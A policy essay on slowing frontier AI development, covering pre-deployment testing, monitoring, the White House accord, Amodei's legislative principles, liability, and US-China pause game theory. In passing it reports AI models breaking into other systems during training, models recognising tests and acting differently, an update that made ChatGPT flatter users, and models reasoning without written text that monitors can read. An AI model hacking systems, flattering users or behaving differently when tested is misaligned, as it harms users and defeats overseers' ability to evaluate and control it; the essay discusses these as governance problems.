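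Company rules do not always cover this period. Calvin also objects that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements its Responsible Scaling Policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mathur reports that Amodei's November proposal for legislation would require developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they start training a frontier model and again before they use it internally. Before training, an assessor cannot test the model itself but can check whether the company could contain it and keep its weights safe.

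Testing a model before internal use delays research fairly little because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would speed up research by a fifth, a two-week wait would set research back by a little over two days. Anthropic has announced a trial of a related measure, a 14-day wait before a new frontier model is used to improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

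Even this test comes too late to prevent an accident during training or the test itself, which is when the summer's break-ins happened, so the barriers around the model have to be ready before it first acts. Developers can also check for problems during training. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or change the training, according to its *How we measure alignment*.

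A single check after pretraining is not enough, because much of what a tester needs to know about a model develops only in later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to IT之家.

### Shorter testing periods

Testing uses up a developer's lead, so developers face the most pressure to shorten it when the race is closest. Four weeks of tests take up a third of a three-month lead, but two thirds of a six-week lead.

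OpenAI's testing periods became much shorter as its competition grew. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but was now giving some testers only days with its newest models. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. In 2024, the Washington Post had reported that OpenAI fit its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

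Automation helps find rare faults because it allows more trials. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 50,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has an 18 percent chance of revealing it, and the chance reaches 95 percent only at 150,000 tasks. Computers can run that many in a few days. But people still need time to notice strange results, work out their causes and think of tests that nobody had automated.

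David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson's resignation essay, in which he blames the companies' culture more than any missing rule. If he is right, a minimum testing period would help less than hoped, because a company could wait the required weeks without testing very carefully.

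More time would not stop models from recognising tests either, though this does not always make them look safer than they are. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test checks for heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so tests may be more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they will misbehave.

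### What monitoring can still catch

Some faults appear only when many people use a model. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively and encourage impulsive decisions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* recounts that OpenAI had tested the update but learned of the problem only through users' reports. OpenAI could withdraw the update within days because it ran the model on its own servers.

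Monitoring is also becoming harder. Much of it consists of reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, and newer models can do more without written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

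A developer that relies on monitoring as its last defence has to protect monitoring much earlier in development, because a model's training determines how much of its reasoning it writes down. Anthropic says it now assesses how a major new algorithm would affect safety and monitoring before using it in training, when rejecting the algorithm means losing only the improvement it would have brought.

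## Setting rules that bind every developer

A developer can decide how carefully to handle its own models, but it can't decide for its rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates what one lab achieves by slowing down alone. In his scenario, where three labs at full speed run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, one lab cuts its research share from 50 percent and keeps it there, while the other two choose whatever suits them best:

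| Research share of the lab that slows down | Rivals' research share | Risk | Risk if all three adopt the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

If the lab slows down alone, it gets 27 to 30 percent of the benefit of a rule that binds all three labs. Most of this comes from removing its own third of the danger, which by itself would lower the risk to about 60 percent. A promise by all three to slow down would not hold either, because at a share of 0.06 percent each could gain by speeding up again.

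In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, so a lab cannot see a rival slow down and then decide to join it. Labs can do this in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. A lone slowdown may therefore achieve more than the table suggests if rivals are watching and willing to join. Otherwise, only a rule that binds every lab will do much.

### What each rule would change

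Rules can reduce the prize for being first, make developers bear more of the harm, change what rivals can see, or limit speed directly. In Gan's model, each of these lowers the 75 percent risk by a different amount:

| What changes | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | The winner gets a quarter of the industry's value instead of half | 49% |
| The share of harm | Each lab counts all the danger from its own research | 33% |
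| What rivals can see | Every lab publishes its capability findings at once | 6% |
| Speed | A common limit that delays the end of takeoff by at most 12 months | 47% |
| Speed | The common limit that is best for the labs | 6% |

A government could reduce the reward for being ahead by taxing very large profits or by dividing its own contracts among several labs. Publishing all findings works as well as the best speed limit, but it would also give them to foreign rivals and criminals. Monitoring is a milder way to change what rivals can see. It lets developers respond to each other sooner but doesn't remove the reward for being ahead.

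### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. The others were Anthropic's Amodei, xAI's Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, in which each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

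1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use, and keep them from hacking into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

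The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. It also lets each company choose its own auditor and testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), writing for the free-market Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

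Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, but audits could still lower the risk by making safety work better. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the old speed. The labs would then speed up, and the risk would settle at 66 percent. The signatories say that turning the four layers into law may make sense over time. This would make the layers binding but would not change the result.

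However, audits can do things the model does not cover. The accord's first layer addresses the kind of fault behind the summer's break-ins, and an outside auditor might have found Google's case months before the company disclosed it. Reports to a board committee also make it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know about a danger. But the companies do not have to publish the results, so rivals and the public may learn nothing from them.

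### Amodei's five principles

Two months after signing the accord, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in detail. They would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents publicly.
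2. A government agency, or evaluators it licenses, tests and audits the models. The agency can block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The agency can extend the wait.
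5. Safety and security standards rise with a model's abilities, and the agency can stop the training or deployment of a model that falls short.

Unlike the accord, this plan would let someone outside the company block a model. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports risk assessments and audits but doubts that they would constrain companies. A company could write one document to comply with the wording of the law and use another to make its real decisions, which he says Anthropic has already done under California's transparency law. The power to block a model therefore matters more than the paperwork, but it is only as reliable as the agency's own tests.

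### Waiting before a model builds its successor

The fourth principle is the only one that limits speed directly. Researchers lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them, so if it makes research f times as fast, a wait of W days sets research back by W × (1 − 1/f):

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
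| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule slows research only a little while people still do most of the work, and slows it more as AI takes over. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. It also limits how often AI can improve itself. A 60-day wait before each model helps build the next allows at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four.

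Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait on its own models that advance the frontier. The wait doesn't apply to safety and security research, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself which research qualifies. The objection is a good one, because much work improves safety and also speeds up development. An AI agent that finds errors in training code, for example, makes the next model safer and gets it finished sooner. Under a legal rule, the agency would need to define the exempt research, and evaluators would need records of what the new model did during the wait.

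Developers could also avoid a rule for "much more capable" models by advancing in steps too small to trigger it. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

### Limits on ability

On the day Amodei published his principles, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

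Their suggested yardstick, which comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Perplexity after pretraining falls fairly predictably as developers add compute and data, so a lab can estimate before a training run whether the model will cross a limit, which few other tests allow.

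Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The three Claude Sonnet models discussed earlier support his first objection, because a limit on perplexity would have barely distinguished them despite their different abilities.

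Kaplan also warned that the measure would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which raises ability without improving text prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed reinforcement learning for some of the summer's trouble, so the limit could make labs depend more on their riskiest method. A regulator could still use perplexity to decide which training runs need approval, and ability tests to decide what the developer may do with the finished model.

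### Liability and insurance

Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules alongside new regulation. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying the regulations should not protect them from lawsuits.

Liability for carelessness does little to slow developers down. Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, but its next model still has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. If it pays only when it is at fault, it expects to pay nothing, so liability gives it no reason to delay the model. Under strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless, it expects to pay $2 billion and would delay if waiting cost less than it saved in expected damages. Strict liability therefore does more to make developers account for the danger from their own research.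 But it would also make them pay for accidents they could not have prevented, which could discourage useful products.

Neither kind works once the damage exceeds what the company owns. Compulsory insurance helps because the developer pays before any accident. Coverage for the same $100 billion would cost at least $2 billion, and an insurer that could see evaluators' reports would charge careful developers less. No insurer could cover human extinction, so the largest risks need direct limits.

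### Evaluators and competition law

Most of these rules depend on someone being able to see what developers do. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. He wants these evaluators to be able to publish their main findings without company edits, as 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"* reports. But Anthropic removed much of what METR found most informative from its autumn report.

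However, an evaluator can check whether a developer is obeying a speed limit with far less than full access. The evaluator needs to know when a training run starts, how much compute goes to capability research and which model the developer's agents use. A law could require developers to give a regulator these facts without exposing their trade secrets.

The labs also can't simply agree on a common speed, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination need government support. Gan notes that American guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying work on standards, weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. He adds that the accord's regular meetings between companies may raise concerns even though they are about safety. A joint limit on research would probably be harder to defend than a shared testing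 method, because it could keep better products from customers. A law would avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal. Altman and Brockman's proposal that labs agree on limits would need this kind of government help.

### Losing ground to China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and the most common objection to any enforced slowdown is that China would use it to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines this with a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower keeps racing and does less effective safety research. The result depends on the kind of rule, and on whether the first country to finish the takeoff period can then protect everyone from the other's AI:

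| Rule in the leading country | World risk if the first to finish ends the danger | World risk if both countries must finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Research uses only older models | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

Caps on risk and waiting periods slow the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, so two developers have very dangerous models at the same time. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole period, and a pause at the start comes before the models are dangerous. The rule about older models resembles Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, though Gan did not design it to match that length. Without a foreign rival, the rule would lower the leader's risk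 from 75 to 68 percent.

The objection is therefore strong against some rules and weak against others. The possibility of being overtaken also limits how far any one country can slow down. The common rule that lowers the risk to 6 percent would let the follower overtake the leading country after about 14 months. To keep its lead, the leading country's labs must put at least 0.85 percent of their compute into capability research.

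A country can instead gain more time to pause by slowing its rival. In Gan's scenario, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader halved the rate at which those ideas spread, it could pause for 15 months rather than 12, and the world risk would fall from 29 to 18 percent. Amodei supports better protection against theft for this reason, along with controls on chip exports, according to The Indian Express.

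### How long an international agreement can last

If both countries paused, neither would lose ground. A one-year joint pause is only slightly safer than a pause by the leader alone, with a risk of 27 percent rather than 29, but the joint pause can continue beyond a year. After two years, the risk is 7 percent if the first country to finish ends the danger and 79 percent if it does not.

Gan argues that such agreements weaken over time. Each country's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumes development catches up faster the longer the pause has lasted. It would need 12 months to reach the leader if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

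The leader therefore has less time to discover the breach and respond. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. A cheat that is caught in time also gets 1.0, because the race resumes. If inspectors find a breach at a rate of m a month and have w months to do so, cheating does not pay when

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)), so mw ≥ 0.383

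Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 0.056. The inspectors then need at least 0.383/0.056 = 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9, and after that at least one country would rather leave than pay for enough monitoring. Changing the terms changes how long a planned three-year pause can hold:

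| Change | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Leader takes two months to respond to a breach | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would in effect last to the end of the pause, because after month 31.8 too little time would remain for a country that cheated to catch up. By the same reasoning, a pause of about two years could hold even at the original cost. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would remove the cause of the problem, but inspectors would then have to find hidden chips as well as hidden training.

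The dates depend heavily on invented payoffs. When Gan uses the risks from his own scenario, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheating rival win than resume it. The leader's threat to race again becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost at once. A sounder lesson is that monitoring is likely to become harder during a pause, so negotiators should plan for more monitoring or an earlier end to the pause.

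Less ambitious agreements need less monitoring. 24 Chasa reports that Amodei would start with bans on clearly dangerous uses and shared tests before release, then limit how fast AI improves itself. He thinks a general pause is unlikely in the near future. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

### Other objections

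Some critics think the leading companies want rules to protect themselves from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says in Freedom Bunker that only companies with large legal teams could comply, so the incumbents would write the rules and shut out everyone else. Amodei's rules would apply only near the frontier, so they would spare most small companies but not a new one trying to reach it. But if the waiting period applied only to models that advance the frontier, as it does in Anthropic's own trial, companies behind the frontier could catch up while the leader waited.

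The opinion site Hot Air, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), goes further and argues that Anthropic and people close to it control the organisations that would do the evaluations. This claim is hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its own risk assessment. But evaluators who rely on developers for access have a reason to stay on good terms with them. A law could reduce this conflict of interest by having the government license evaluators, assign them to companies and pay them from a fee on all developers.

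Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could shut it down. An agency that can stop a training run could use that power against a company the president dislikes, or fail to use it when the president thinks the danger is a hoax. Amodei's plan includes a defined procedure for blocking a model, but this only partly addresses the problem. Legislators could also write the conditions for blocking a model into the law, require the agency to publish its reasons, and allow a quick appeal to a court. These limits would make abuse harder but also slow the agency down, so it should be able to order a short halt during an appeal.

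The last objection is that people will die during a delay whom AI could have saved. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 5 million people die worldwide each month. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a month's delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, a month's delay by all the labs at racing speed lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points, which is equivalent to an expected saving of more than 160 million lives if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Even if it would kill only one person in thirty, the delay would save about as many lives as it lost. The argument depends on how much safety work achieves, so someone who thinks that extra time makes AI no safer should still reject the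 delay.

### When each rule has to start

A rule can come too late to work even if it is well designed. These are roughly the latest points at which each would still do most of its good:

| Rule | When it has to be in place | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Before any limit on speed | Nobody can enforce a limit without them |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Before the first very large accident | A later law may not reach earlier conduct, and the company may be bankrupt |
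| Protection against theft | Before a pause | It gives the leader more time before a rival catches up |
| Limits on ability | Before the training run that would cross them | The finished model can already escape or be stolen |
| Waiting period | Before AI does most AI research | It costs days at first and months later |
| Common limit on speed | At the start of the takeoff period | Early safety research protects every later model |
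| International pause | When inspectors are ready, and before the countries are nearly equal | Monitoring becomes more expensive as catch-up time shrinks |

The time limit on an international agreement starts when the pause begins, so countries can sign early and use the time before the pause to count chips and train inspectors. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan describes, the United States and China agree in 2029 but do not pause until 2035. The pause would last until 2040, much longer than the 19 months in Gan's example, so it would need cheaper monitoring or stricter terms.

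Congress could separate the decision from the start date in the same way, by passing a speed limit now and having it take effect when evaluators report that AI is doing most of a lab's research. Companies would lose almost nothing until then, which should make the law easier to pass, and legislators would not have to agree on a slowdown in the middle of an 18-month takeoff. Amodei admits that laws take time and wants companies to set voluntary standards in parallel. Those standards would give the agency tested rules to start from, but until the law took effect, any company could abandon them.
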